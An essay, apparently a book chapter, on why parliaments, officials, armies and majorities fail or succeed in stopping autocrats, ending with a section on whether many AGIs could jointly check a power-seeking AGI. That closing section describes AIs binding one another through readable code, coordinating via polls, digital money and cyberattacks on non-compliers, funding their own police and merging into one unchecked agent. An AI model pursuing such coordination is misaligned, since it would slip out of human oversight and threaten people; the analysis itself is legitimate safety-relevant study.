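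When Fujimori closed Peru's congress in 1992, around 80 per cent of Peruvians polled approved. *Democracy I Like* found that Germans and Poles punished attacks on elections and liberal institutions more than attacks on majority rule. But in a Polish experiment reported in *Citizens as a democratic safeguard?* (2024), voters firmly disliked attacks on core electoral institutions but didn't change their votes.

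Historical comparisons are also hard to interpret. Leaders tend to commit open violations when they feel strong enough to get away with them or when they are desperate, and either condition affects how well resistance works. Voting again in Istanbul was also far safer than marching in Caracas.

An autocrat can also use a clear line to judge exactly how far he can go without resistance. In the example, a ban on jailing or disqualifying challengers would protect only the last sixth of Ana's chance to vote him out. A line protecting the courts or the electoral rules would come early enough to help, but only if people cared when someone crossed it. Hungary's old constitution required four fifths of parliament to agree on how to draft a new one. In July 2010, Fidesz used its two-thirds majority to delete that rule, and no mass protest followed.

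## Why parliaments, officials and soldiers give way

When the public fails to stop an autocrat from exceeding his powers, a few hundred legislators, officials and officers may still be able to. He needs officials to draft his laws, legislators to approve them and officers to enforce them. These people know one another by name, meet in the same buildings and can take a vote, so they should find it much easier to act together than a crowd of strangers does.

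Twice in the twentieth century, a parliament voted to hand its powers to a man who then ended democracy. The sociologist Ivan Ermakoff, in *Ruling Oneself Out* (2008), calls this a collective abdication. Understanding Society's *Non-action in times of catastrophe* explains that a group that abdicates surrenders and also declares its surrender legitimate.

### Berlin, March 1933

Hitler became chancellor of Germany on 30 January 1933 at the head of a coalition. After the Reichstag (parliament) building burned on 27 February, an emergency decree suspended basic rights, and the police and Nazi paramilitaries used it against his opponents. On 5 March his coalition won 340 of the 647 seats. He then asked for an Enabling Act that would let the cabinet make laws without parliament for four years, including laws that departed from the constitution. It needed two thirds of the votes, with two thirds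 of the members present.

Before the Reichstag voted on the Enabling Act, the government excluded all 81 Communists, and 26 of the 120 Social Democrats were in custody or had fled. The documents in Morsey's *Das »Ermächtigungsgesetz« vom 24. März 1933* (2010) show that the government also prevented a boycott through a new rule that counted members who stayed away without leave as present. The Reichstag adopted the rule by an overwhelming majority on the day of the vote. The spokesman of the main Catholic party, the Centre, had seen no reason to oppose it. When the Social Democrats asked for the release of ten arrested colleagues, the Centre abstained because it couldn't tell which of them faced criminal charges.

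The Enabling Act passed on 23 March 1933 by 444 votes to 94. According to the Bundestag's *Das „Ermächtigungsgesetz“ vom 23. März 1933*, only the Social Democrats voted against it, and it would have won the required two-thirds majority even if the Communists had been there to vote against it.

The 444 included 72 members of the Centre. If those 72 alone had switched to No, the Act would still have passed with 69 per cent of the vote. If the 19 members of the Bavarian People's Party, another Catholic party, had also voted No, it would have failed by six votes. The Centre's members therefore had to consider what other parties would do as well as what their own colleagues would do.

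Letters written before the vote show that members of parties that voted Yes understood what they were being asked to approve. Eugen Bolz of the Centre told his wife that whatever the party did would be disastrous. Reinhold Maier, from a small liberal party, wrote home that the Weimar state was buried. A Bavarian deputy named Wiedemann compared the decision to signing one's own death sentence.

The Centre's chairman, Ludwig Kaas, had negotiated with Hitler the day before. Hitler promised to respect the judges, the federal states, the churches and the position of the president, but said he would carry out his plans under emergency powers if the Act failed. On the morning of the vote Kaas passed this on to his colleagues, warned them that refusing would have unpleasant consequences, and declined to recommend a decision. The former chancellor Heinrich Brüning called the Act the most monstrous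 demand ever made of a parliament and said he could hardly vote for it, but in the end he did.

The Centre had expected Hitler's promises in writing, but the letter never came. He included most of them in his speech to the Reichstag that afternoon, some in a weaker form. For example, the party had wanted him to deny that he planned to interfere with the courts' independence, but he said that judges would keep their posts and that their verdicts must show "elasticity".

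### Vichy, July 1940

In June 1940, after Germany had defeated the French army, Marshal Philippe Pétain became prime minister of France and sought an armistice. Pierre Laval, his deputy, then urged parliament to let Pétain write a new constitution. Parliament met on 10 July in the casino at Vichy, a spa town where the government had taken refuge.

e-lyco's *80 parlementaires qui ont dit NON à Pétain* (2020) counts 846 remaining members out of 907 in 1939. Only 670 of them took part. Of the 176 who were absent, 27 were at sea after leaving France by ship in June. Chemins de mémoire's *10 July 1940* adds that the Communists had lost their seats after the German-Soviet pact of 1939, and that the fighting had killed some members and kept others away. It gives the result as 570 in favour, 80 against and 20 abstentions, although other counts have 569 in favour. Even if all 176 absentees had come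 and voted No, the motion would have passed by more than two to one.

The motion's single article gave the government "all powers" to issue a new constitution under Pétain's authority. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *10 juillet 1940, le jour où 10 médecins ont sauvé l'honneur* reports that some members had spent a sleepless night in their cars because the hotels were full, but that nobody could doubt what the article meant.

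### Fear, error and sympathy

Many people at the time thought the members had simply been afraid. Léon Blum, the former Socialist prime minister, who voted No, later recalled fear of fascist gangs in the street, French soldiers in nearby Clermont-Ferrand, and Germans in Moulins. The Assemblée nationale's commemorative speech *Discours Vichy Hommage 80 parlementaires* describes the pressure from Laval and his followers as almost physical.

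Ermakoff answers this in a later article, *Abdication and political collapse*, published in Politika. The Nazis threatened the Social Democrats more than the Centre, yet all 94 Social Democrats who could attend voted No. They still had something to lose, since some of them thought abstaining might let the party survive in some form. In Vichy, the 80 who voted No were as close to the soldiers as the 570 who voted Yes. Fear alone therefore can't explain the votes, but it may still have been necessary. It is hard to imagine the Centre voting for the Act if it had felt safe.

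A second explanation is that the members misjudged Hitler. Oskar Farny of the Centre claimed after the war that nobody in 1933 could have known what Hitler would do. But in February 1933 Bolz publicly warned that the Nazis thought the state was entitled to do anything, and in early March Kaas accused them of wanting a monopoly of power. A confidential party memo from about then recalled what had happened to the Catholic party in Fascist Italy. The Politika article argues that people who say they were deceived often chose first and found their reasons afterwards.

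This is good evidence that the Centre was not ignorant, but weaker evidence that Hitler's promises didn't matter, since its members could have expected a dictatorship and still hoped it would leave Catholic schools alone. Deutscher Bundestag credits the promises with winning the votes he needed. Morsey concludes that the members knew how important their vote was and that the promises impressed them.

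Sympathy with the autocrat seems a poor explanation for why members of parliament empowered him. Some historians suggest that Germany's Centre Party half agreed with Hitler, because it wanted a hierarchical society and was never fully committed to democracy. But people who welcome a change don't usually agonise over it, and one Centre deputy, Friedrich Dessauer, told Brüning days later that the decision had been among the hardest of his life. Sympathy fits Vichy poorly too, because French voters had elected the lower house in 1936, when the left-wing Popular Front won.

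### Each member waits for the others

Ermakoff thinks most of the members were undecided and were looking to their colleagues. They didn't want to stand alone on either side, and they didn't know where the others stood. He calls the result *alignment*, in which people in a group make their own choice indistinguishable from everyone else's.

A made-up example shows how this can lead to surrender. Suppose a deputy wants her whole party to vote No. The table gives her losses in each case, counting both danger and disgrace.

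| | Her colleagues vote No | Her colleagues vote Yes |
|---|---|---|
| She votes No | 0 | −10 |
| She votes Yes | −6 | −4 |

The deputy votes No if she thinks her colleagues are more than 50 per cent likely to vote No. If threats double her loss from voting No alone to 20, she needs to be about 73 per cent sure. A party whose members are each 60 per cent sure that the others will vote No would then switch from No to Yes, although none of them likes the Act any better. Threats can therefore work by making people doubt their colleagues, even people who would face the danger if others joined them. The protesters in the earlier coordination game could avoid any loss by staying at home, but a deputy who has to vote can lose by being alone on either side.

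Kaas seems to have understood this. Clara Siebert, another Centre deputy, reported him saying that no one could bear the responsibility of an individual vote, so the vote had to be "depersonalized" by making it unanimous. Morsey dates her account to 1945, so it may not preserve his exact words, but it fits his refusal that morning to recommend a decision.

Ermakoff distinguishes three ways a group can reach agreement. In *sequential alignment*, some members commit themselves publicly and others follow, as in Granovetter's cascades. Politika gives the example of the night of 4 August 1789, when the nobles in France's National Assembly gave up their feudal rights. At first, attacks on feudalism made some of them indignant, and others hesitated. Then the duc de Châtelet announced that he was giving up his own rights. One noble after another did the same, followed by clergy and representatives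 of the towns, and by half past two in the morning the old legal order was finished. During the session, one alarmed member had passed the chair a note asking him to close it because nobody was in control of himself.

With *local knowledge*, members privately sound out the colleagues they know and guess from their answers what the whole group will do. The Centre's members could learn more than this because they held a trial vote among themselves before the public one. Landesbildungsserver Baden-Württemberg's *Das Ergebnis der Abstimmung* reports that Bolz withheld his support in the trial vote and then gave way to the majority. If members of a party have agreed to vote together, a trial vote can reveal a dissenting minority and lead it to give in.

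*Tacit alignment* happens without conversation, when everyone sees the same public event and works out how it will affect the others. Hitler's speech may have aligned the Centre's deputies in this way. A deputy who didn't believe his promises could still expect them to win over some of her colleagues, and knew that those colleagues might expect the same of her.

The Social Democrats also aligned with one another, but on refusing. Josef Felder, who voted No as a deputy, describes their debate (Felder, in *Otto Wels*). Some wanted to send the Reichstag's president, Hermann Göring, a sharp protest and leave Berlin. Otto Wels, the party's leader, and Kurt Schumacher opposed them. Luise Schröder said that nobody must stay away, and that she would go even if the Nazis tore her to pieces. Undecided Social Democrats had heard several colleagues promise to go, while undecided Centre members had heard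 their chairman decline to give advice at their meeting that morning.

In 2010 the journal *Social Science History* published three essays on Ermakoff's book and his reply. Howard Kimeldorf's *Social Science as If History Mattered* (2010) praises the book highly and stresses how puzzling it is that both parliaments gave up power after long public discussion. Ari Adut's *Interest, Collusion, and Alignment* (2010) observes that the theory is meant to cover any group that faces persecution, not only parliaments. According to Ermakoff's reply, *Motives and Alignments* (2010), Adut also pointed to the fear of retaliation in July 1940 and warned against playing down opportunism. Some members may have voted Yes because they hoped to do well under Pétain.

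Ermakoff accepts that a theory of decisions must address motives. Politika allows that some people change sides because they expect to gain, and that others will resist whatever happens. Most members are between these groups and wait for a signal, so a few opportunists could influence many colleagues who don't share their ambitions.

The title of John Hall's essay, *Abdication, Collective Alignment, and the Problem of Directionality* (2010), points to another difficulty. Members' wish to agree with their colleagues explains why a party votes as a block, but not which way it votes. Ermakoff treats the direction as open until somebody gives a signal. This fits the Centre's Yes and the Social Democrats' No equally well, so testing the theory would require evidence of what members expected of one another before they voted. But much of the surviving testimony is from years later, when members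 who had voted Yes had an obvious reason to say they had only gone along with the rest.

### Officials who adapt

Officials can't vote a law down, but a government needs them to write and apply its laws. In early March 1933, Hitler wanted to execute Marinus van der Lubbe, the Dutchman accused of setting fire to the Reichstag, although arson carried only a prison sentence. *‘Self-Coordination’ and Its Origins* (O'Byrne, 2022) describes how Franz Schlegelberger, the senior official in the justice ministry, told the cabinet that punishing people under a law that didn't exist when they acted was beneath a civilised country. Yet on 24 March he presented a draft law that allowed such punishment, and van der Lubbe was executed the following January. By then Schlegelberger had also presented decrees that punished criticism of the government and set up special courts.

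Historians call this voluntary adaptation "self-coordination" and often explain it by the officials' conservative or Nazi sympathies. O'Byrne doubts that these sympathies are enough, because many of the same people had served the Kaiser and then helped to set up a democracy in 1918 and 1919. He attributes the adaptation instead to how ministries work. When Nazi gangs were entering factories and throwing out elected workers' representatives in spring 1933, Johannes Krohn, a labour ministry official, drafted a law that let the state authorities carry out the purge in an orderly way, and so his ministry kept its influence.

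An official who refuses also has less power than a legislator whose vote is needed, since the government can have someone else draft the law. If the law will be written anyway, he may tell himself that he can at least make it less harmful. But the government can't replace a whole ministry in a week, so each official's excuse depends on the others being willing to do the job. Officials' beliefs probably mattered too, since the new government purged those it distrusted, and those who stayed were more likely to accept its aims.

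### How plotters win over an army

Soldiers face a similar choice when some officers attempt a coup. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that a coup is more like a coordination game than a battle, which the stronger side wins, or an election, which the more popular side wins. Most officers want above all to end up on the same side as the rest of the army, because a split could lead to civil war. They will therefore go along with a coup if they expect everyone else to, and hold back if they expect it to fail, whatever they think of the plotters.

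Coup plotters win by making their success look certain, which Singh calls "making a fact". They head for the radio station because a broadcast reaches every barracks at once, and each commander knows the others have heard it. The plotters claim to speak for the whole armed forces whether or not they do, and if nobody contradicts them, the claim can come true. In Ghana in April 1967, a lieutenant with about 120 men seized the radio station in the capital and announced that he had taken over. His coup collapsed the same day, but he had come surprisingly close to succeeding for such a junior officer.

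Singh studied coup attempts around the world between 1950 and 2000. Those led by top commanders succeeded about two thirds of the time, those led by middle-ranking officers about two fifths, and those from the lower ranks a little over a quarter. His theory predicts this order, since generals can call meetings and give orders that make their side seem to be winning. But generals also control more troops and know better when to strike, so these figures don't show why their coups succeed more often.

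The Soviet coup of August 1991 is a better test, because the plotters included the defence minister and the head of the KGB and had overwhelming force. Vice-president Gennady Yanayev's hands shook during their televised press conference. That evening, the state news showed Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, defying them from the top of a tank. Commanders across the country now had reason to doubt that the coup would succeed, and it failed within three days. Crowds had also gathered around Yeltsin's headquarters, so the broadcasts weren't the only cause.

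Defenders of a constitution can use the same method. When Spanish officers took the parliament hostage in February 1981, King Juan Carlos appeared on television in uniform and ordered the army to uphold the constitution. Any commander who had been waiting to see which side would win now knew that all the others had heard the king's order too.

### Why insiders fear one another

Insiders are the most likely to remove a dictator. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Svolik counted 303 dictators who lost power between 1946 and 2008 by means other than natural death or a constitutional procedure.

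| How the dictator lost power | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coup | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Coups removed more than six times as many dictators as popular uprisings did, which supports Tullock's view that a dictator has most to fear from the people around him. But the categories overlap, since generals sometimes stage coups in response to mass protests. The table also leaves out cases where insiders could have removed a ruler but didn't.

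In Svolik's explanation for this restraint, a dictator who shares power with a group of allies is tempted to take more of it, for example by promoting his own men in the security service. The allies could deter him by threatening a coup, but they can't be sure what he is doing, and they may be killed if a coup fails. So they let small moves pass. If he gets away with enough of them, he becomes what Svolik calls an established autocrat, whom his allies can no longer credibly threaten. This helps to explain why dictators who have lasted many years are less likely to fall to a coup.

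Even allies who agree that the ruler has gone too far may be afraid to tell one another. Suppose a minister needs to recruit five colleagues, and each is 90 per cent likely to keep the secret. The chance that all five will keep it is 59 per cent, and with ten it falls to 35 per cent. A colleague who hears of the plot may also suspect a trap, in which case the safest thing he can do is report it.

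Rulers can deliberately increase this fear. In July 1979, days after Saddam Hussein became president of Iraq, he called a meeting of senior party members where a supposed conspirator read out the names of others. Guards led the named men away one by one, while those still seated began shouting their loyalty. Saddam then made some of the survivors take part in the executions, so they could no longer easily present themselves as his opponents.

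Insiders sometimes overcome their mistrust. After Stalin died in 1953, his colleagues feared the secret police chief, Lavrenty Beria, more than they feared one another. Nikita Khrushchev sounded them out one at a time, although any of them could have warned Beria, and in June army officers arrested him at a meeting of the leadership. Removing Beria did not make the system of government freer. Khrushchev later became the Soviet leader, and in 1964 his colleagues secretly agreed to remove him.

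## When majorities do stop an autocrat

Coups have removed far more dictators than popular uprisings have, but that doesn't show how often uprisings succeed once they begin. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that nonviolent ones had succeeded about twice as often as violent ones.

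### Counting campaigns

*The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) extends the count to 2019. The count includes mass campaigns that tried to remove a national leader or win independence for a territory, but not campaigns for narrower goals, such as higher wages or a change in the law. Of the 628 campaigns, 325 relied overwhelmingly on protests, strikes and other nonviolent methods, and 303 involved organised armed resistance. A campaign succeeds if it achieves its goal within a year of its peak and the researchers judge that the campaign was the reason.

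By the end of 2019, 565 of the campaigns had finished.

| Outcome | Nonviolent campaigns | Violent campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 51% | 26% |
| Limited success | 16% | 12% |
| Failure | 33% | 61% |

The 51 per cent success rate does not measure a majority's chance of stopping a rising autocrat. Many of these campaigns faced a colonial power or a dictator who had ruled for years, and all of them had already solved much of the problem of getting people to act together.

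Chenoweth attributes the difference to nonviolent campaigns attracting more people from more parts of society, which gives them more ways to influence those who keep the regime running. Movements in three countries did this without having to defeat an army. In Serbia in 2000, security forces refused orders to shoot at demonstrators. In South Africa, strikes, boycotts and sanctions led many white business owners to voice support for the movement against apartheid. In Sudan in 2019, trade unions and professional associations stopped cooperating with the government.

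### The 3.5 per cent figure

Chenoweth later noticed that no campaign in the original data had failed after at least 3.5 per cent of the population took part in its largest event. In the United States, that is about 12 million people. Activists called this the "3.5 per cent rule", and many took it as a target.

In a 2020 discussion paper, Chenoweth reported two exceptions. A revolt in Brunei in 1962 failed with about 4 per cent of the population taking part, and the uprising in Bahrain that began in 2011 failed with more than 6 per cent. Bahrain's Sunni monarchy had recruited many of its police abroad, so they had few ties to the mostly Shia protesters, and neighbouring states sent forces to help the monarchy.

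Chenoweth also warned against treating the figure as a law. It describes past campaigns, few of which grew that large. Most successful campaigns won with fewer people, and their organisers were not aiming for 3.5 per cent. A movement that gets that many people onto the streets for one day may lack the years of organising and the wider public sympathy that such a crowd used to indicate.

If people join protests when they expect to win, as Kuran's theory holds, a huge crowd may be partly a result of the regime's collapse. Leipzig's largest demonstrations came after the security forces had backed down.

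### Were the opponents already weak?

The same doubt applies to the comparison between violent and nonviolent campaigns. People may choose peaceful protest where the regime is weak or reluctant to kill, and take up arms where peaceful protest is hopeless. Nonviolent campaigns would then win more often even if their methods made no difference.

Chenoweth replies that nonviolent campaigns remain far more likely to succeed than violent ones after accounting for the type of regime, its repression and its military capacity. Observers also tend to call a regime weak only after it has fallen. Many regarded Omar al-Bashir's government in Sudan as immovable before it fell in 2019.

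This is a good answer to the claim that nonviolent movements only beat obviously weak governments, but it is less convincing about weaknesses researchers can't measure, such as soldiers' private doubts. If protesters sense that the soldiers won't shoot, they have good reason to march instead of buying guns, and the soldiers' reluctance then explains both why they chose nonviolence and why they won.

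Missing cases could also distort the result. Suppose the data contain 300 finished nonviolent campaigns, of which 153 succeeded. If governments had crushed another 150 before they grew large enough for anyone to count, the true success rate would be 34 per cent. But lowering the rate to 26 per cent, the figure for violent campaigns, would take 288 missing failures, and more if some armed groups also failed unnoticed. Missing cases could therefore account for much of the gap but probably not all of it.

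Campaigns don't divide neatly into violent and nonviolent either. About 40 per cent of the nonviolent campaigns had a violent fringe. Syria's 2011 uprising began with peaceful protests and became a civil war after the government attacked them, so a researcher has to decide whether to count it as a failed nonviolent campaign or a failed violent one.

### Why protest now fails more often

In each decade from the 1960s until about 2010, more than 40 per cent of nonviolent revolutionary campaigns succeeded, with a peak of 65 per cent in the 1990s. Since 2010 the figure has been below 34 per cent. The success rate of violent campaigns has fallen even further, to 8 per cent.

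Governments may have learned from earlier revolutions. They infiltrate movements, divide them, and provoke them into violence that then justifies a crackdown. The United States has also become less willing to press its allies to respect human rights. Chenoweth puts more weight on changes in the movements themselves:

- They are smaller. The average campaign involved 2.7 per cent of the population at its peak in the 1990s, but only 1.3 per cent since 2010.
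- They rely heavily on demonstrations and neglect general strikes, which do more economic damage and are harder to ignore.
- They organise through social media, which can fill a square within days but doesn't produce people who can negotiate or plan the next step. It also helps the police to identify participants.
- More than half now have a violent fringe, up from about a third before 2010.

The two kinds of explanation are hard to separate. If police agents provoke some of a movement's violence, the movement is more violent partly because the government is cleverer.

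Protesters also launched more nonviolent campaigns in the 2010s, 96 compared with 60 in the previous decade. If campaigns have become easier to start, more of them will start with little support, and the average success rate will fall even if a well-organised movement is as likely to win as before.

### Democracies that recover

The campaigns Chenoweth studied mostly begin after a ruler is entrenched. Researchers at V-Dem have studied what happens when a country starts to become more autocratic. They call it a *U-turn* when the decline in democracy is followed by a closely linked recovery, for example because voters or protesters reacted against the leader responsible. The recovery must start within five years of the end of the decline.

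In *When Autocratization is Reversed*, Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2024) found 98 democratic declines that were reversed, in 65 countries between 1900 and 2022. These U-turns made up 48 per cent of all declines, and 70 per cent of those in the last 30 years. In 93 per cent of them, the country regained or exceeded its earlier level of democracy. The version published in 2025 gives similar figures of 52, 73 and 90 per cent.

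These figures are much better than the record of democracies in trouble, partly because they include autocracies that became harsher and then relaxed again. V-Dem's policy brief of January 2025 covers only declines that began in democracies. Of the 49 since 1994 with a known outcome, democracy survived in eight and broke down in 41. Just over half of the countries where it broke down restored it soon afterwards. Democracy therefore survived or soon returned in about 30 of the 49 cases, although most of those 30 went through a period of autocracy first.

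Many of the recoveries didn't last. *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr, 2025) examines countries that went from democracy to autocracy and back. Before 1994, about 80 per cent of them stayed at their regained level of democracy for at least five years. Since then, nearly 90 per cent have not. The only two that did, Malawi and Mali, stopped being democracies in the sixth year.

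The test is strict, because a country can slip below the level of democracy it regained and still hold fair elections. But the reasons Nord and colleagues give for these relapses apply widely. The old leader's judges and officials stay in their posts, and the new leader often finds his predecessor's powers useful. In 2015 Maithripala Sirisena became president of Sri Lanka by promising to limit the presidency after Mahinda Rajapaksa's authoritarian rule. Three years later he dismissed his prime minister and tried to appoint Rajapaksa instead. Zambians voted out an autocratic president in 2021, but Nord and colleagues classify the country as an autocracy again in 2025.

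The judgment that a democracy has avoided breakdown can change quickly. In January 2025, V-Dem's brief listed the United States among recent examples of democracies that had done so. By V-Dem's figures, American democracy then declined more that year than in any other since the data begin in 1789.

The brief recommends acting early. In successful recoveries, the decline stopped about four years after it began, on average, and had started to reverse within about six. No democracy that had broken down regained its earlier level after more than a decade of decline, with the possible exception of Bolivia. Hungary will test this pattern, since voters removed Orbán after 16 years.

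The pattern suggests that acting early works but doesn't prove it. Some leaders may fall quickly because they were weak from the start, and those still in power after ten years are, by definition, the ones nobody managed to stop.

### South Korea, December 2024

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law. He accused the opposition, which controlled the National Assembly, of paralysing the government and sympathising with North Korea. The constitution required him to end martial law if a majority of the Assembly's 300 members demanded it.

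| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 10.30 p.m. | Yoon declares martial law on live television |
| About 11 p.m. | A military decree bans all political activity, including the Assembly's, while police restrict entry to its grounds. The opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, uses a livestream to ask citizens to go there. He and the speaker, Woo Won-shik, climb over the fence |
| Shortly before midnight | Special forces begin landing in the grounds by helicopter |
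| About 12.30 a.m. | Soldiers break windows to enter the main building, and staff block their way with furniture and fire extinguishers |
| About 1 a.m. | All 190 members present vote to end martial law |
| Soon afterwards | Soldiers start to leave the building |
| About 4.30 a.m. | Yoon announces that he will lift martial law, and the cabinet approves |

The Assembly needed 151 votes, so the police and soldiers could have prevented a valid vote by keeping out another 40 members. The 190 members who voted included 18 from Yoon's own party, whose leader had condemned the declaration within half an hour.

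All four requirements of a successful check were present the night Yoon declared martial law in South Korea. The threat to democracy was obvious, and older Koreans remembered the killing of protesters in Gwangju under martial law in 1980. Yoon was unpopular and had little to offer the people whose obedience he needed. Members of the Assembly could watch on their phones as colleagues climbed the fence, so each had reason to expect that enough others would come. They voted to lift martial law about two and a half hours after the declaration, before the army controlled the building.

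The crowd outside numbered only a few thousand, whereas 3.5 per cent of South Koreans would be about 1.8 million. A small crowd was enough because it only had to obstruct the soldiers until the Assembly could vote, not bring down the government.

The soldiers' behaviour mattered at least as much. The commander of the special forces later testified that Yoon had ordered him to get the members out of the chamber, but his troops never did. In its ruling on Yoon's removal, the Constitutional Court credited the quick vote to citizens' resistance and to the passive way soldiers and police had carried out their duties.

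Once the immediate danger had passed, party loyalty returned. Impeachment needed 200 votes, and it failed on 7 December because nearly all of Yoon's party walked out. After a week of huge demonstrations, the Assembly impeached him on 14 December by 204 votes to 85, and at least 12 members of his party voted in favour. A Gallup Korea poll that week found that 75 per cent of the public supported impeachment, but most of his party's supporters still opposed it.

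Yoon's guards blocked a first attempt to arrest him, but the authorities detained him in January 2025. On 4 April the Constitutional Court unanimously removed him from office. Lee won the election on 3 June with 49 per cent of the vote, but the candidate of Yoon's party got 41 per cent. In February 2026 a court in Seoul sentenced Yoon to life imprisonment for leading an insurrection.

V-Dem's brief concludes that legislatures can usually do very little to stop a democratic decline once it has begun. South Korea's National Assembly could stop the president because his opponents already held a majority and the constitution gave that majority a specific power to overrule him. The Assembly might not have stopped a popular president whose party controlled it.

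### Poland, October 2023

Poland's Law and Justice party had governed for eight years before the election of 15 October 2023. It had filled the Constitutional Tribunal with allies and put public television under loyal managers. It still came first, with 35 per cent of the vote, but three opposition lists together won 54 per cent and 248 of the 460 seats. Turnout was about 74 per cent, the highest since the end of communism.

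Polish voters could remove Law and Justice without first agreeing that it threatened democracy. Some opposed its near-total ban on abortion, and others were angry about inflation. They also did not have to trust one another, as protesters must. A majority therefore needs much less agreement and trust to remove a government by election than by protest, as long as officials count the votes honestly and the loser leaves.

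The opposition parties also avoided a problem that had hurt Hungary's united list in 2022. They cooperated in elections to the upper house but ran separately for the lower one, where seats were allocated roughly in proportion to votes. One of their three lists, Third Way, was centrist and fairly conservative. Moderate supporters of Law and Justice could switch to it without voting for the left or for Donald Tusk, the former prime minister whom many of them disliked. By Svolik's reasoning, they probably had to give up less to punish the government.

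Law and Justice never had the two-thirds majority that let Fidesz rewrite Hungary's constitution, but it left enough allies in office to obstruct its successors. Bianchi and colleagues describe how the Constitutional Tribunal blocked Tusk's attempts to make public media independent, and how President Andrzej Duda, an ally of the old government, resisted bills to reform the Tribunal. Tusk could achieve little unless he bypassed these obstacles, which would itself weaken the rule of law. In 2025 Poles elected another president backed by Law and Justice. Nord and colleagues still rate the country as less democratic than it was in 2015.

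### What the successes have in common

Six conditions recur in these cases, but the evidence for some is much better than for others.

| Condition | Evidence in favour | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Security forces unwilling to shoot | Serbia, Leipzig and Seoul, with the opposite result in Minsk and Bahrain | Their reluctance may be the result of a regime's weakness |
| A unified opposition | Comparisons of several recoveries; Poland and Brazil | Hungary's opposition united in 2022 and did worse |
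| Speed | Recoveries usually begin within about six years; Seoul | Weak leaders may simply fall sooner |
| Existing organisations | Leipzig's peace prayers, Sudan's unions, South Korea's parties | Mostly case studies |
| A public signal that everyone sees | Models of coordination; the broadcasts in Seoul and Spain | Few real cases isolate its effect |
| A clear violation | Seoul and the Istanbul election of 2019 | Most Peruvians approved of Fujimori's self-coup in 1992 |

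The behaviour of the security forces is the best-supported explanation for why some majorities succeed, because it distinguishes successful protests from otherwise similar ones that failed. It matters much less in an election that the government is willing to lose.

The case for unity depends on which examples researchers choose. Democracy Digest's *International support can fuel democratic resurgence* summarises a V-Dem study of eight countries where democracy recovered, including South Korea after an earlier decline. Five factors seemed to help: a unified opposition working with civil society, mass mobilisation, limits on the executive, changes of government and international support. But because the study covers only recoveries, it can't show how often the same factors were present where democracy died. Venezuela's opposition, for instance, was united and drew huge crowds between 2015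 and 2017 but still failed to remove Maduro.

The last two conditions in the table rest on the fewest cases. There are good theoretical reasons to expect that an obvious violation, announced to everyone at once, will help people act together. But a more patient autocrat than Yoon would avoid giving his opponents such a signal.

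## Whether many AGIs would check a defector better than people do

South Korea's National Assembly stopped martial law within hours, partly because its members could see one another arriving. AGIs could exchange this kind of information in a fraction of a second and might have ways to trust one another that people lack. If many AGIs of similar strength lived under shared rules and one tried to gain power over the rest, these advantages might remove several of the obstacles that keep human majorities from acting. Nobody has built such a population, so the arguments on both sides rest on theory and historical analogy.

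### Promises that bind

In the public-goods game, Ben's promise to protest gave Ana no reason to join him. If Ana and Ben were AGIs, each could make its help depend on the other's and let the other read the code that enforces this.

Game theorists call the result a *program equilibrium*, a term that the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004. Each player chooses a program to act for it, and each program can read the other's code before deciding. Suppose Ana and Ben face a defector with the same payoffs as before, so that resisting costs an AGI 3 and is worth 2 to each of them. Ben chooses this program:

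*If the other program is identical to this one, resist. Otherwise, stay out.*

| Program Ana chooses | What Ana does | What Ben does | Ana's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same as Ben's | Resists | Resists | 1 |
| Always stay out | Stays out | Stays out | 0 |
| Always resist | Resists | Stays out | −1 |

Ana does best by choosing the same program as Ben. Staying out while Ben resisted would be worth 2 to her, but she can't get that result, because Ben's program resists only if hers will too.

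Matching code exactly is fragile, since one extra space would make the two programs differ. Later researchers designed programs that look for a proof that the other will cooperate, so programs with different code can cooperate too. But if both AGIs choose programs that always stay out, neither gains by switching alone. Ana and Ben have turned a free-riding problem into a coordination game, which is easier to solve, but they could still both end up staying out.

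Larger groups also find it harder to complete a pact that needs every signature. If a pact among 1,000 AGIs takes effect only when all of them have signed, each signature is essential and nobody can free-ride. But if each AGI has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing to sign through some fault, all 1,000 will sign only 37 per cent of the time. A pact that allows for a few missing signatures is more robust, but it gives each AGI a reason to hope that it can be one of those that don't sign.

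The signatories could punish those who stay out, which is Olson's selective incentive again. The philosopher Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* suggests that AIs could make joint decisions through online polls, pool money in digital currencies and use cyberattacks against those that don't comply. He imagines them starting with strikes, then funding shared research. Eventually they might pay for police forces to protect ordinary AI systems from rogue humans and rogue AIs. Such a force could stop a defector, but Goldstein presents it as a step towards war with humanity, because it might grow strong enough to fight off a small country.

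Binding promises would also make it harder for a defector to buy off some of the others. In the divide-and-rule game, the victim lost 6 by giving in and the other group gained 1 by going along. If two AGIs are equally likely to be the victim, each expects to lose 2.5. If both bind themselves beforehand to resist, each loses only 1 and the defector gains nothing by attacking. Both should sign, although the one that turns out not to be the victim would have done better without the promise.

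### Merging instead of cooperating

AGIs might go further and become a single agent. Wei Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared two AIs that want to cooperate with two companies that do. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss opportunities because each knows things the other doesn't. Companies that merge avoid some of these problems but find it harder to make their managers and staff serve the owners. Dai thought merging might be much more attractive to AIs, since two AIs could create a third to pursue the goals of both.

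Dai returned to the idea in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), where he described AIs combining their *utility functions*. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number for how much an agent wants it. Suppose two equally strong AGIs want the same 100 units of resources for different purposes, and a fight would destroy 20 of them. Each expects to get 40 by fighting, but a merged agent could devote 50 to each purpose. To guard against cheating, they could build the new agent where both can inspect it and gradually hand over their resources to it.

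A merger ends free-riding because it leaves no separate agents to free-ride on one another. But if 99 AGIs merge to stop the hundredth, they become one agent that nobody else can check. People who had counted on the spread of power among many AGIs to keep them safe would then depend entirely on the merged agent's goals.

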